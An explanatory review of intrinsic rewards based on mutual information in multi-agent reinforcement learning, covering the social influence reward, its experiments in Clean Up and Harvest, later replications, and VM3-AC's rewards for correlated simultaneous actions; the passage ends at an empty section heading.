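# Intrinsic rewards for specialisation, cooperation and competition among learning agents

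## Background: several learning agents, added rewards and mutual information

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward; training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in the same environment. Besides rewarding the task itself, designers sometimes reward a relation between agents, such as how much one agent's action changes what another does next, or how easily an observer could tell the agents apart by watching them. They hope the added reward will produce a division of labour, cooperation or (less often) competition that the task's reward alone would not have produced. Most of these added rewards are based on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty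 about another.

### Several learners in one environment

Clean Up is a small grid world that researchers have used since 2018. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a river stays fairly clean. The river keeps filling with waste, and cleaning it earns no reward. The apples grow some distance from the river, so an agent has to choose between cleaning and eating. Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five agents in Clean Up for *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*. A group's total reward was closely correlated with the amount of waste it cleaned (a correlation of 0.88). In the best group, three agents mostly cleaned and two mostly ate. This kind of stable division of work, in which agents do different parts of a task, is called specialisation. A weaker group had the same three-to-two split, but its agents were worse at their jobs.

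A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each of an agent's available actions, given what the agent has observed so far. All agents act simultaneously, their joint action moves the environment to a new state, and each agent then receives a new observation and a reward. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. In the standard formal model, the Markov game, agent i's reward is a function Rᵢ(s, a) of the state s and the joint action a, so it can depend on what every agent does. Learning is harder than in the single-agent case because whenever one agent's policy improves, the environment changes from the other agents' perspective. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem, called non-stationarity.

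The task reward, which many papers call extrinsic, is the reward the environment gives for the task itself. It can be private, so that only the agent that eats an apple gets the point, or shared, so that every agent receives the same number, typically the group's total. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes the usual model of the shared case, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). The team has one reward, and each agent has a local policy that depends only on its own history of observations and actions. Sharing the reward removes the conflict of interest but creates the credit assignment problem, because a single number for the whole team doesn't show which agents earned it. For example, if one agent cleans usefully while another wanders about, both receive the same reward.

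Private reward turns Clean Up into a social dilemma, a game in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. For two players, write R for each player's payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires that R > P, that R > S, and that 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns exploiting each other. It also requires greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both. With T, R, P and S at 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each instead of 3. Mutual defection is then an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Under fear without greed, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and the difficulty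 is reaching it.

Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use any information during training, including the full state and the other agents' policies, but each finished policy acts on local observations alone. Amato knows of no formal definition of the term and interprets it broadly. Parameter sharing, a common technique within this approach, trains several agents with one set of network weights. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network receives each agent's index number along with its observation so that the output can differ from agent to agent.

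### Why designers add rewards

An intrinsic reward is one that the designer adds for a property of behaviour, whether or not that behaviour advances the task. The oldest reason for adding one is that task reward may be too rare to learn from. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MIR*, built mazes for two or three agents in which one agent must, for example, open a door for another, and the team earns nothing until every agent has reached the goal. A standard learner with no added reward had a best average score of 0.80 on a six-by-six map (the maximum is just under 2) and never exceeded 0.04 on maps of twelve by twelve or larger. NovelD, an intrinsic reward for novel observations, raised the score on one twelve-by-twelve map from 0.01 to 0.94. Random network distillation, an older novelty reward, left that score at 0.01 and lowered the six-by-six score from 0.80 to 0.24. The choice of added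 reward therefore matters a good deal, even among novelty rewards.

Agents that train together also tend to behave alike. Kim, Oh and Kim (2026), in *Prism*, observe that fully shared networks "often collapse into homogeneous behaviors". Whether this hurts performance depends on the task. In their tests, full sharing beat separate networks on a foraging task and on StarCraft battles, where good play mostly means that everyone goes for the same target. Separate networks did better when each agent controlled different body parts of one simulated robot. Giving a shared network each agent's index number does not reliably solve the problem. *HyperMARL* (2024) traces the failure to interference between gradients, in which an update that suits one agent undoes what another has learned. Mixing index numbers with observations in the same network makes this interference worse. Giving every agent its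 own network avoids it, but then the agents no longer learn from each other's experience, and training needs more data. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) treats that drawback as the reason to ask when differences between agents are worth having. Rewarding agents for behaving differently is one way to encourage such differences while keeping the shared network.

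In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in nine social dilemmas. In their version of Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough others are cleaning, an agent does better by just eating. The mean return was 0 with private reward, 970 with fully shared reward, and 1,780 when each agent gave a companion's reward half the weight of its own. This fits the idea that credit assignment is easier when agents keep some private reward. But half weighting did worse than full sharing in another environment, where agents gain by giving each other tokens (299 against 505).

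Selfish learning can succeed. In Commons Harvest, where apples regrow only if agents leave enough unpicked, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that self-interested learners sustained good results in all five training runs with two to four players, but that results collapsed with five to seven. Sharing the task reward is an obvious remedy, but it requires someone to give one agent's reward to another. Rewards for influence or coordination appeal to designers partly because an agent can often compute them from what it sees the others do.

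Whatever the reason for the addition, the usual recipe is a weighted sum:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β is at least zero, and the designer usually finds it by trial. If it is too large, an agent can earn more by not finishing the task. Suppose that finishing earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, that an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and that the intrinsic reward is 0.1 a step with β = 0.2. An agent that finishes at step 40 collects 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, while an agent that never finishes collects 2. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, identify another problem with the sum that is specific to teams. One agent's exploration can temporarily lower the team's reward, its partners adapt as though the joint plan had failed, and coordination breaks down. They propose maximising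 the intrinsic return subject to the constraint that the task return does not fall below its previous level, though most of the literature still uses the sum.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the standard definitions, here for variables with finitely many values. The entropy of a variable X is the average amount of information needed to determine its value:

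H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

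The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two distributions. The divergence from a coin with a 90% chance of heads to a fair coin is 0.53 bits, and in the other direction it is 0.74 bits.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y:

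I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is also the divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. A third form, useful for rewards, is the divergence between p(y|x), the distribution of Y given a particular x, and p(y), the overall distribution of Y, averaged over x. All three forms give the same number, and swapping X and Y leaves it unchanged, so we can't tell from the mutual information between two agents' actions which agent is responding to the other.

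In this example, two agents, A and B, play a miniature Clean Up where one cleaner is enough. At each step, each agent either cleans or eats. In the first three rows of the table, each agent cleans half the time and eats the other half.

| Behaviour | Both clean | A cleans, B eats | A eats, B cleans | Both eat | I(A;B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| Always equal | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
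| Always opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Fixed roles | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

When the agents choose independently, seeing B's action leaves the uncertainty about A's action at 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. When they always match or always do opposite things, seeing B's action removes all uncertainty about A's, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Mutual information measures how strongly the actions depend on each other, whether that dependence is helpful or harmful. It is therefore the same in both cases, even though agents that always take opposite actions have one cleaner and one eater at every step, while matching agents spend half their time with nobody cleaning and the other half with nobody eating.

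The last row is perhaps less expected. A always cleans and B always eats, which is clear specialisation, yet the mutual information between their actions is zero. Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable, and these actions have no entropy because they never vary. A reward based on mutual information can therefore reward only behaviour that varies. For the same two agents, the mutual information between identity and action is 1 bit if we pick one of them at random, because its action reveals which agent it is.

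Agents in one environment often see the same things, and this can create dependence without any interaction. Suppose both agents clean whenever the river looks dirty, which is half the time, and eat otherwise. Their actions always match and share 1 bit, although neither takes any notice of the other. Conditional mutual information corrects for this by measuring the dependence that remains once a third variable S is known:

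I(X;Y|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|Y,S)

The state of the river determines both actions, so their mutual information conditional on that state is 0. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Two independent fair coin flips have zero mutual information, but given whether they match, each flip determines the other, and their conditional mutual information is 1 bit. The definition of a reward based on mutual information must therefore include which variables, if any, are conditioned on.

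### A predictor in place of the true probabilities

In the miniature example all the probabilities are known. With neural-network policies and long histories they usually are not, and designers train a second network to stand in for them. Say the reward concerns I(X;Y). The predictor looks at y and outputs a distribution q(x|y), its guess about x. Its average penalty for surprise, −E[log q(x|y)], can never be smaller than the true conditional entropy H(X|Y), because no guess does better on average than the true conditional probabilities. Putting this larger quantity in place of H(X|Y) gives a lower bound:

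I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|y)]

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) credits the bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). The bound falls short of the true mutual information by exactly the average divergence between the true p(x|y) and the guess q(x|y). This gap is zero when the predictor is perfect, and ordinary training of the predictor shrinks it. In the always-equal case above, where the true value is 1 bit, a predictor that gives 90% probability to the right action yields 1 + log₂ 0.9, or about 0.85 bits. A predictor that gives each action 50% yields 0. One that gives the right action only 10% yields about −2.3, which is still a valid lower bound but useless.

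*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) was an early paper to use the bound as a reward. Its predictor predicted an agent's actions from the state they led to. At each step the agent can receive log q(x|y) − log p(x), which is positive when the predictor, given y, assigns the true x a higher probability than p(x). This prior probability is easy to calculate when x is, for instance, the label of one of n agents picked at random, since then p(x) = 1/n. In other cases it may not be possible to calculate.

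The reward can rise because behaviour has become more informative or merely because the predictor has improved, and early in training it may reflect the predictor more than the agents. Estimates also get worse as the true mutual information grows. Poole and colleagues found that existing lower bounds then have high bias or high variance, and one popular bound, which compares K samples, cannot exceed log K however strong the dependence. This hardly matters when there are ten agents to tell apart, since identity carries at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, but it may matter for long trajectories.

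### Three choices in designing a reward

A designer who rewards mutual information first has to choose which two variables to measure it between. The influence reward links one agent's action to what another agent does, the identity reward links an agent's label to its behaviour, and empowerment links actions to the future states they can bring about. *R3DM* (2025) links a role, a learned label that an agent's policy depends on, to the agent's future trajectory. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards both the link between an agent's actions and what its partner then observes, and the link between what the agent observes of its partner and what it does next, so each agent gains from influencing and from being influenced. As the fixed-roles case showed, the same behaviour can earn the maximum reward under one pairing and none under another.

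Most designers reward the dependence, but putting a minus sign in front of the same formula rewards an agent for being hard to read, which might well be useful against an opponent. The predictor-based lower bound is much less trustworthy for this purpose. Raising it guarantees at least that much mutual information, but lowering it does not guarantee that the mutual information is low, because the agent may only have found behaviour on which this particular predictor does badly and a better one would do well. Poole and colleagues also give an upper bound, which would be the right tool, but it requires knowing one of the conditional distributions exactly.

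Finally, rewards differ in whose benefit they count, if anyone's. An agent receives the influence reward for changing what others do, whether or not this helps the agent or those it affects. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) contrasts this with empowerment, where the designer must decide whose control over the future to maximise. The formula is otherwise the same, but an agent behaves selfishly if it maximises its own control and altruistically if it maximises another agent's.

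## Rewarding influence over other agents' actions

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) proposed the influence reward so that self-interested agents could learn to coordinate without seeing one another's rewards. In its experiments, the influence reward raised the group's total reward in two social dilemmas, and *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) lists it among the routes to cooperation in Clean Up. This result needs explaining because the formula doesn't refer to cooperation.

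### How the reward works

Suppose that one agent, the influencer, acts first, and that another, the follower, sees this action before choosing its own. The influencer's reward for that step comes from four operations:

1. Take the follower's probabilities for its next action, given what the influencer actually did.
2. Swap in each action that the influencer could have taken instead (a counterfactual action), hold everything else fixed, and run the follower's policy again.
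3. Average the resulting probabilities, weighting each of the influencer's actions by how likely the influencer was to take it. The average is the policy of a follower that cannot see what the influencer did.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the probabilities in step 1 to this average.

With several followers, the influencer receives the sum. For influencer k and followers j, the reward is

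cₖ = Σⱼ D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) ‖ p(aⱼ | z) ), where p(aⱼ | z) = Σ p(aⱼ | ã, z) p(ã | z)

Here aₖ and aⱼ are the two agents' actions, ã ranges over all the actions the influencer could have taken, and z is everything else the follower's choice depends on, namely its observations and its network's memory. Holding z fixed rules out dependence that arises only because both agents see the same river. Replacing the influencer's action directly makes the measure directional, unlike mutual information.

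The link to mutual information takes one line. In situation z the influencer takes action aₖ with probability p(aₖ | z), so its average reward from follower j is

Σ p(aₖ | z) D( p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) ‖ p(aⱼ | z) ) = I(Aₖ; Aⱼ | z)

This is mutual information written as an average divergence, with z held fixed. Jaques and colleagues reward the agent with the divergence for the action it took, rather than the average over all its actions, so that it can learn which actions had the effect. They caution that whether a trained policy maximises mutual information "depends on the learning dynamics".

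As an example, let the influencer go left or right with equal probability, and let the follower copy it 90% of the time. A follower that could not see the influencer would go left half the time. When the influencer goes left, it earns

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

and by symmetry it earns the same for going right. If the follower instead does the opposite 90% of the time, the two terms change places and the reward is still 0.368 nats.

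An influencer whose action is certain gets no reward. If it always goes left, the average in step 3 contains only one action, so the follower's average policy equals its actual policy and the divergence is zero, even if the follower would go right if the influencer did. The next table gives the reward in nats for influencers of different predictability, with a follower that copies 90% of the time.

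| Influencer goes left | Reward for going left | Reward for going right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 90% of the time | 0.025 | 1.238 | 0.146 |
| Always | 0 | – | 0 |

When an agent moves left 90% of the time, its rare move to the right brings about fifty times as much reward as its usual move to the left. An agent trained on this reward alone would therefore move right more often, until it chose both directions equally. The agent that always cleans in the fixed-roles example thus earns no influence reward, however useful its reliability is to its partner.

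Whether an influencer's actions count as predictable depends on z, which in Jaques and colleagues' formula is the follower's information. An influencer that follows a strict rule can therefore still earn the reward if it reacts to something the follower cannot see, because its actions are then unpredictable to the follower.

They also tried other ways of comparing the two sets of probabilities and found that the choice mattered little, though the proof does not cover all of them. The best basic run in Harvest, the second of their two games, used pointwise mutual information, log [p(aⱼ | aₖ, z) / p(aⱼ | z)] for the action the follower actually took, which also averages to the mutual information. The best basic run in Clean Up used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose average is not the mutual information.

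### Three versions

In the basic version, the training program reads the action probabilities directly from the follower's policy network. Influencers have to act before followers within each step, because otherwise their actions would depend on each other. An agent can't be both an influencer and a follower. Of the five agents, the best runs had one influencer in Clean Up and three in Harvest.

In the message version, every agent also sends one symbol from a small vocabulary at each step, and the others receive it at the next step. Each agent has one policy for acting, which learns only from task reward, and another for choosing symbols. The message policy receives the influence reward, which here measures how much the symbol changed the listeners' next actions, and may also receive task reward. In Clean Up, the best setting gave the message policy no task reward.

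In the learned-model version, agents need no access to each other's networks. Each agent trains an extra network to predict what the others will do next, given their previous actions and its own view of the game. It then computes its influence reward by feeding this network actions that it did not take. An agent's action at one step influences what the others do at the next, so every agent can influence every other. Wrong predictions make the reward inaccurate, so Jaques and colleagues reward an agent only for influence over agents it can see. They accept that this may encourage agents to stay near each other. Later work has combined influence with other intrinsic rewards. *PIMAEX* (2025), for example, combines it with curiosity to guide exploration.

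### The original experiments

In both games, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. It can also fire a beam, which lowers its own reward by 1 and that of any agent it hits by 50. Clean Up has the polluted river already described. Harvest poses the same dilemma as Commons Harvest, and its apples regrow faster when more are left nearby.

Each group had five agents with separate networks, private task rewards and a limited view of the map. They learned with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), a standard algorithm that gathers experience from many copies of the environment in parallel. For each kind of agent, Jaques and colleagues searched at random over hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the weight on the influence reward, and reported results for the best setting, run with five random seeds. The final scores are the group's total reward.

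| Agents | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, no added reward | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, message version | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned-model version | 392 | 588 |

All six influence scores are above the baseline, but only three are above the matching scores for inequity aversion, and no single version of influence beat inequity aversion in both games. Inequity aversion, an intrinsic reward borrowed from behavioural economics, penalises an agent for earning less than the others and, with a separate weight, for earning more. Unlike the influence reward, it requires each agent to know the others' rewards. Jaques and colleagues write that influence agents surpassed the earlier results in these environments, but this is true only if one picks the best version for each game. They also took the inequity-aversion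 scores from previous work, so the two methods did not go through the same search.

The more useful comparisons are with agents that were built the same way but received no influence reward. Seeing what other agents are doing might help an agent do better, and learning to predict them might improve its network, even without a reward for influence. Both helped somewhat, but the influence reward helped further in both games, so the extra information does not explain the whole gain. Agents with a message channel also did better for most of training when they received the influence reward.

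Tuning may explain some of the influence agents' advantage. They had more settings to search over, including the number of influencers, the choice of divergence and the schedule for phasing in the reward. The best weight on the influence reward ranged from 0.146 to 4.825 across versions and games, a factor of 33, so a designer could easily miss it. The advantage persisted when Jaques and colleagues averaged over each method's five best settings, though those settings were still selected by search.

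They also built a small environment to check that the reward works as intended. One agent is shut in a box, and another can either open it or keep eating apples, which never run out. After training, ordinary A3C agents opened the box in 0% of runs, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88%, usually within the first few steps. The influence reward jumped when the box opened, since a freed agent can do many things that a trapped one can't. This is good evidence that the reward produces influence, but weaker evidence about cooperation, because the most influential action happened to help the other agent and, with unlimited apples, required giving up almost no reward.

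A high-scoring run in Clean Up shows more clearly how influence might help a group. The single influencer learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Its movements were in effect a signal to another agent that could not see the apples. That agent could tell from them whether any apples had grown, and it adjusted its plans accordingly. By this description, the influencer gave the group information but did no cleaning. This run is only one example, chosen from the successful ones.

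Jaques and colleagues point out that total reward is an awkward measure in these games. Some Harvest runs scored very high because one agent had never learned to collect apples, which left fewer agents to strip the patches. Following earlier practice, Jaques and colleagues discarded those runs. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* later found that Commons Harvest yields the most reward with only one agent in it, and Guo and colleagues found that in the open version of the game a single defector severely reduces everyone else's returns. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), in a version where a beam temporarily removes its target from play, agents harvest sustainably by shooting each other out of the game rather than by holding back. A high total in Harvest can therefore come from agents restraining themselves or from agents excluding others. As a check, Jaques and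 colleagues multiplied the total by an index of equality, and the influence agents still finished highest.

The same weakness appears when agents pursue the total reward directly. Jaques and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus a weighted sum of the others' rewards. These agents reached higher totals than the selfish baseline, with the best results at a weight of 0.85. But in Clean Up, some agents cleaned for the others and ate nothing. In every group in the search that scored above 20, at least one of the five members earned nothing.

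### Later tests

Heemskerk's master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Utrecht University, 2020), returned to both games with a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It proposed combining curiosity with empowerment, the family of rewards to which Jaques and colleagues assign influence, and compared several models with and without intrinsic rewards. It found no conclusive evidence that the intrinsic rewards changed the outcome, and PPO failed altogether in Harvest. Heemskerk did not tune the hyperparameters and qualifies both findings for that reason. The best weights varied widely in the original search, so a null result at untuned settings is little evidence of what the reward can do at its best, though it does suggest that adding the reward without tuning is unlikely to help much.

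*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used the influence reward as a baseline for a method in which agents give each other part of their reward. Its version of Clean Up was smaller, with four agents on an eight-by-eight map, and harder in one respect, because agents had to walk to the waste to remove it instead of firing a cleaning beam from a distance. The paper also used Coingame, in which each of two agents gains 1 for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2. Over five seeds, the influence reward hardly improved the group's total in either game. Agents trained on the group's total did better in both, though in Clean Up two of the four received nothing.

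The results look better when agents already share a reward. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added the influence reward to MADDPG, a standard algorithm for centralised training with decentralised execution, in simple physical simulations with five agents and five seeds. Higher is better in all four rows, including those with negative returns.

| Task | MADDPG alone | With influence reward | With MAGIC |
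|---|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey | 34.1 | 42.9 | 57.6 |
| Predator Prey, ten agents | 15.3 | 26.8 | 51.2 |
| Cooperative Navigation | −24.5 | −23.9 | −18.8 |
| Cooperative Competitive | −2.3 | −1.3 | −0.7 |

The gain in navigation is smaller than the variation between seeds. The gains in pursuit are large, and proportionally larger with ten agents than with five.

MAGIC, proposed by Yu and colleagues, changes the influence reward in two ways. It uses a learned model of the environment to measure how an action alters teammates' situations over the next three steps, whereas the original reward measures only their immediate response. It then multiplies this effect by a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the step went well for the team. Their motivating example is a predator that has a strong but harmful influence on a teammate, forcing it off its route and letting the prey escape. Removing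 the multiplier lowered the Predator Prey score from 57.6 to 47.3, and looking only one step ahead lowered it to 41.8. In this task at least, ignoring delayed effects therefore hurt performance more than rewarding harmful influence did. A version that rewarded any kind of influence over three steps still beat the original influence reward.

Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, modify the influence reward for use in Overcooked, a cooking game in which a team shares one score. An agent earns this reward only if its action raises the predicted chance that a teammate will take a particular follow-up action within a few steps. Lowering that chance earns nothing, so a teammate that reliably does the opposite would no longer bring the agent as much reward as one that complies. The follow-up is the action expected to change the state of the kitchen most, but a big change is not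 always useful. Sheng and Paleja note that raw influence need not help the task, and later in training they steer agents towards teams that scored well.

Kong and colleagues found little benefit with private rewards, while Yu and colleagues found considerable benefit with shared ones. This difference would make sense if the influence reward helps agents coordinate but does nothing to resolve conflicts of interest. But the pattern is only suggestive, because the two studies used different algorithms and tasks, and the original experiments did show gains with private rewards.

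The comparison with inequity aversion is also dated. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retested inequity aversion with PPO. Settings were chosen on three seeds and agents were then trained from scratch on eight new ones, which is stricter than reporting the best setting from a search. Inequity-averse agents with access to the others' true rewards did very badly in Commons Harvest, where the group's final average was −1,935. An agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine whoever is ahead, and the agents either fired at each other or almost stopped harvesting. In Clean Up, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner, so agents stopped eating when the penalty for being ahead was strong.

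Mohamed and colleagues got better results by having each agent estimate the others' rewards from its own experience and also count the rewards they could expect soon. In Clean Up, all five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. Together they earned about 12% less than the most productive group, whose agents valued each other's true rewards directly but whose poorest member earned nothing. This more even split broke down when agents had a restricted view of the map, like the one in the original influence experiments. Mohamed and colleagues describe the influence reward as another way to avoid sharing rewards but do not test it, so its performance under the same procedure is unknown. The dilemmas are still hard for much more capable agents. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) puts current frontier models into open-ended versions of both games, and none of the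 models fully resolved either dilemma.

### Does influence lead to cooperation?

The argument that this reward should lead to cooperation has three steps: the reward makes agents' actions depend on each other, agents whose actions depend on each other are coordinating, and coordination benefits the group.

The claim about dependence is the best supported, because the reward in the basic version directly measures dependence and the box experiment shows agents seeking it out. But an influencer controls only its own actions, not how others respond. It can increase its influence by varying its behaviour more, looking for situations in which others are responsive, or making its actions informative enough that others learn to watch them. The group clearly learns something only in the last case. In the learned-model version, an agent can also be rewarded for influence that exists only in its model's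 predictions.

It is harder to accept that dependence amounts to coordination, because copying another agent and doing the opposite earn the same 0.368 nats, whichever of them the task needs. Jaques and colleagues suggest that influence is arguably necessary for coordination, and give the example of two agents handling an object together, where each must respond to the other. That seems right when each agent has information the other lacks, but wrong for a group with settled roles, whose members can coordinate without watching each other. If anything, the reward discourages this kind of specialisation, because an agent earns more by varying its actions. This may be one reason why the most successful influencer behaviour that Jaques and colleagues describe was signalling, where the variation carries information.

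As for the benefit to the group, Jaques and colleagues concede that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways, and that the outcome may depend on the task and on the balance between the two rewards. The fining beam shows how. An agent that sometimes fires and sometimes doesn't gives its neighbours a strong reason to react to whatever it does. The higher totals in Clean Up and Harvest do show that the groups did better on average, but some of the gain may have come from easier learning. Jaques and colleagues themselves suggest that when agents' actions depend on each other, each agent's training signal becomes less noisy. In Harvest the agents without the reward had barely learned to play, so there was a lot of room for improvement of that kind. (Whether the reward also shifts the group to a different equilibrium is a separate matter.)

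Their reply to the worry about harmful influence applies to the version in which agents influence each other through messages. A listener can ignore messages, and its acting policy learns only from task reward, so it should come to respond to a symbol only if responding tends to earn it more apples. A speaker trained for influence then has to send something useful. To support this, they sampled 100 combinations of settings and seeds for both games and found that the agents most influenced by messages also earned more task reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence also exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps, as one would expect if listeners respond selectively.

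This is a good argument, and the correlations fit it, but they don't show which way the effect runs. An agent that is already good at finding apples may simply have more occasions to use a message. Speakers' symbols and listeners' actions had high mutual information at moments of high influence, but this finding is close to circular because influence is a measure of that dependence. The argument also doesn't carry over to the other two versions, because although an agent can learn to ignore a symbol, it can't ignore another agent that blocks its path or fines it 50.

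Jaques and colleagues add that the result may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly. A speaker that sends unreliable symbols loses its influence as the listener learns to ignore them, but a single encounter gives the listener no time to learn this. Even with repeated encounters, a speaker does not always have to be reliable. Suppose the listener gains three apples by following an accurate message and loses one by following a false one. It then benefits from following as long as more than a quarter of the messages are accurate, so a speaker could mislead it most of the time and keep its influence. In the best Clean Up setting, the message policy was not rewarded for apples, so it had no incentive to mislead. In Harvest, it also learned from the speaker's own task reward, which gave it an incentive to do so.

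The listener's freedom to ignore messages protects the listener but not bystanders, the agents affected by a policy whose objective leaves out their interests. In Harvest, a speaker can earn its influence reward by sending a symbol that leads the listener to an untouched patch. The listener can gain apples this way, while the other three agents lose whatever would have regrown there.

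## Rewarding joint action and joint exploration in teams

When agents share one task reward, no agent gains at a teammate's expense. The team can still fail, because a good plan may need several agents to change their behaviour at once. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *PMIC*, illustrate this with Wildlife Rescue, a game in which two agents have to choose between three animals. If each agent reaches an animal, the team's reward is:

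| | Partner rescues A | Partner rescues B | Partner rescues C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rescues A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent rescues B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent rescues C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both agents should rescue A. But early in training the partner chooses roughly at random, so choosing A earns −6.3 on average while choosing C earns 3.7. Once both agents choose C, either can raise the reward to 6 by switching to B, and the other then does better by switching too. They end up at B with a reward of 7. This is an equilibrium because an agent that switches to A alone lowers the reward to −30. Between A and B, A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it more than 47% of the time.

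One remedy is to reward dependence between the agents' simultaneous actions, in the hope that they will change plans together. Another is to reward the team for reaching new situations, so that it tries more plans.

### Correlating simultaneous actions

The influence reward is awkward for simultaneous action, because either the follower waits for the influencer or the influence arrives one step late. In *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) want agents to coordinate within a single step, like wolves closing in on prey together. Rewarding the mutual information I(aᵢ; aⱼ | s) between two agents' actions in state s is not enough, because it is zero whenever the agents choose independently given the state, whatever their policies.

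Their algorithm, VM3-AC, therefore gives every agent the same random vector z at each step, along with its observation. This works like a coin that everyone can see. If both agents go to A on heads and to B on tails, their actions share 1 bit of information although neither has seen what the other did. Kim and colleagues add the mutual information of every pair of agents to the task reward and replace it with the predictor-based lower bound. For agent i in a team of N, the reward at each step becomes

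r + β H(aᵢ | s) + (β/N) Σⱼ [ log q(aᵢ | aⱼ, s) + log q(aⱼ | aᵢ, s) ]

where r is the team's task reward, j ranges over the teammates, and q is a network that predicts one agent's action from another's. The entropy term rewards varied actions, and the logarithms reward actions that are predictable from a teammate's. An agent does well on both if it varies its behaviour in step with the others.

Kim and colleagues tested VM3-AC with seven seeds in four kinds of continuous-control task: pursuit, navigation, treasure collection, and multi-walker, which needs tight coordination. VM3-AC scored highest in all of them. Two other methods scored below it but above the same actor-critic algorithm with no added reward: the learned-model version of the influence reward, and MAVEN, which rewards mutual information between a shared random variable and the agents' trajectories. In a pursuit task with four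 agents, where two are needed to catch prey, VM3-AC agents explored in pairs early in training, while agents rewarded only for entropy tended to explore separately. VM3-AC also beat five other methods on three StarCraft maps with sparse rewards.

A trained team has no central source of random vectors, so Kim and colleagues tried replacing z with its mean, a vector of zeros. In pursuit with two, three and four agents, the teams scored 409, 743 and 1,147, about the same as the 413, 734 and 1,123 they scored with the shared vector. With z constant, the agents' actions are independent given what they observe, so the mutual information that training rewarded is gone. The similar scores suggest that correlated actions help agents find a good joint policy but aren't needed to carry it out, which fits the earlier example of fixed roles with zero mutual information.

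It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the reward. Kim and colleagues simplify the computation by replacing H(aᵢ | s) with the entropy of aᵢ given both s and z. This leaves out the variation that z causes, which is what the agents have in common. With two agents, the simplified intrinsic rewards can't add up to more than zero on average, because a teammate's action never predicts an agent's action better than z does. Agents that ignore z already reach this maximum. Removing z lowered performance in multi-walker, so z helps, but it may help mainly by making the agents explore together.

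### Coordinating on a bad plan

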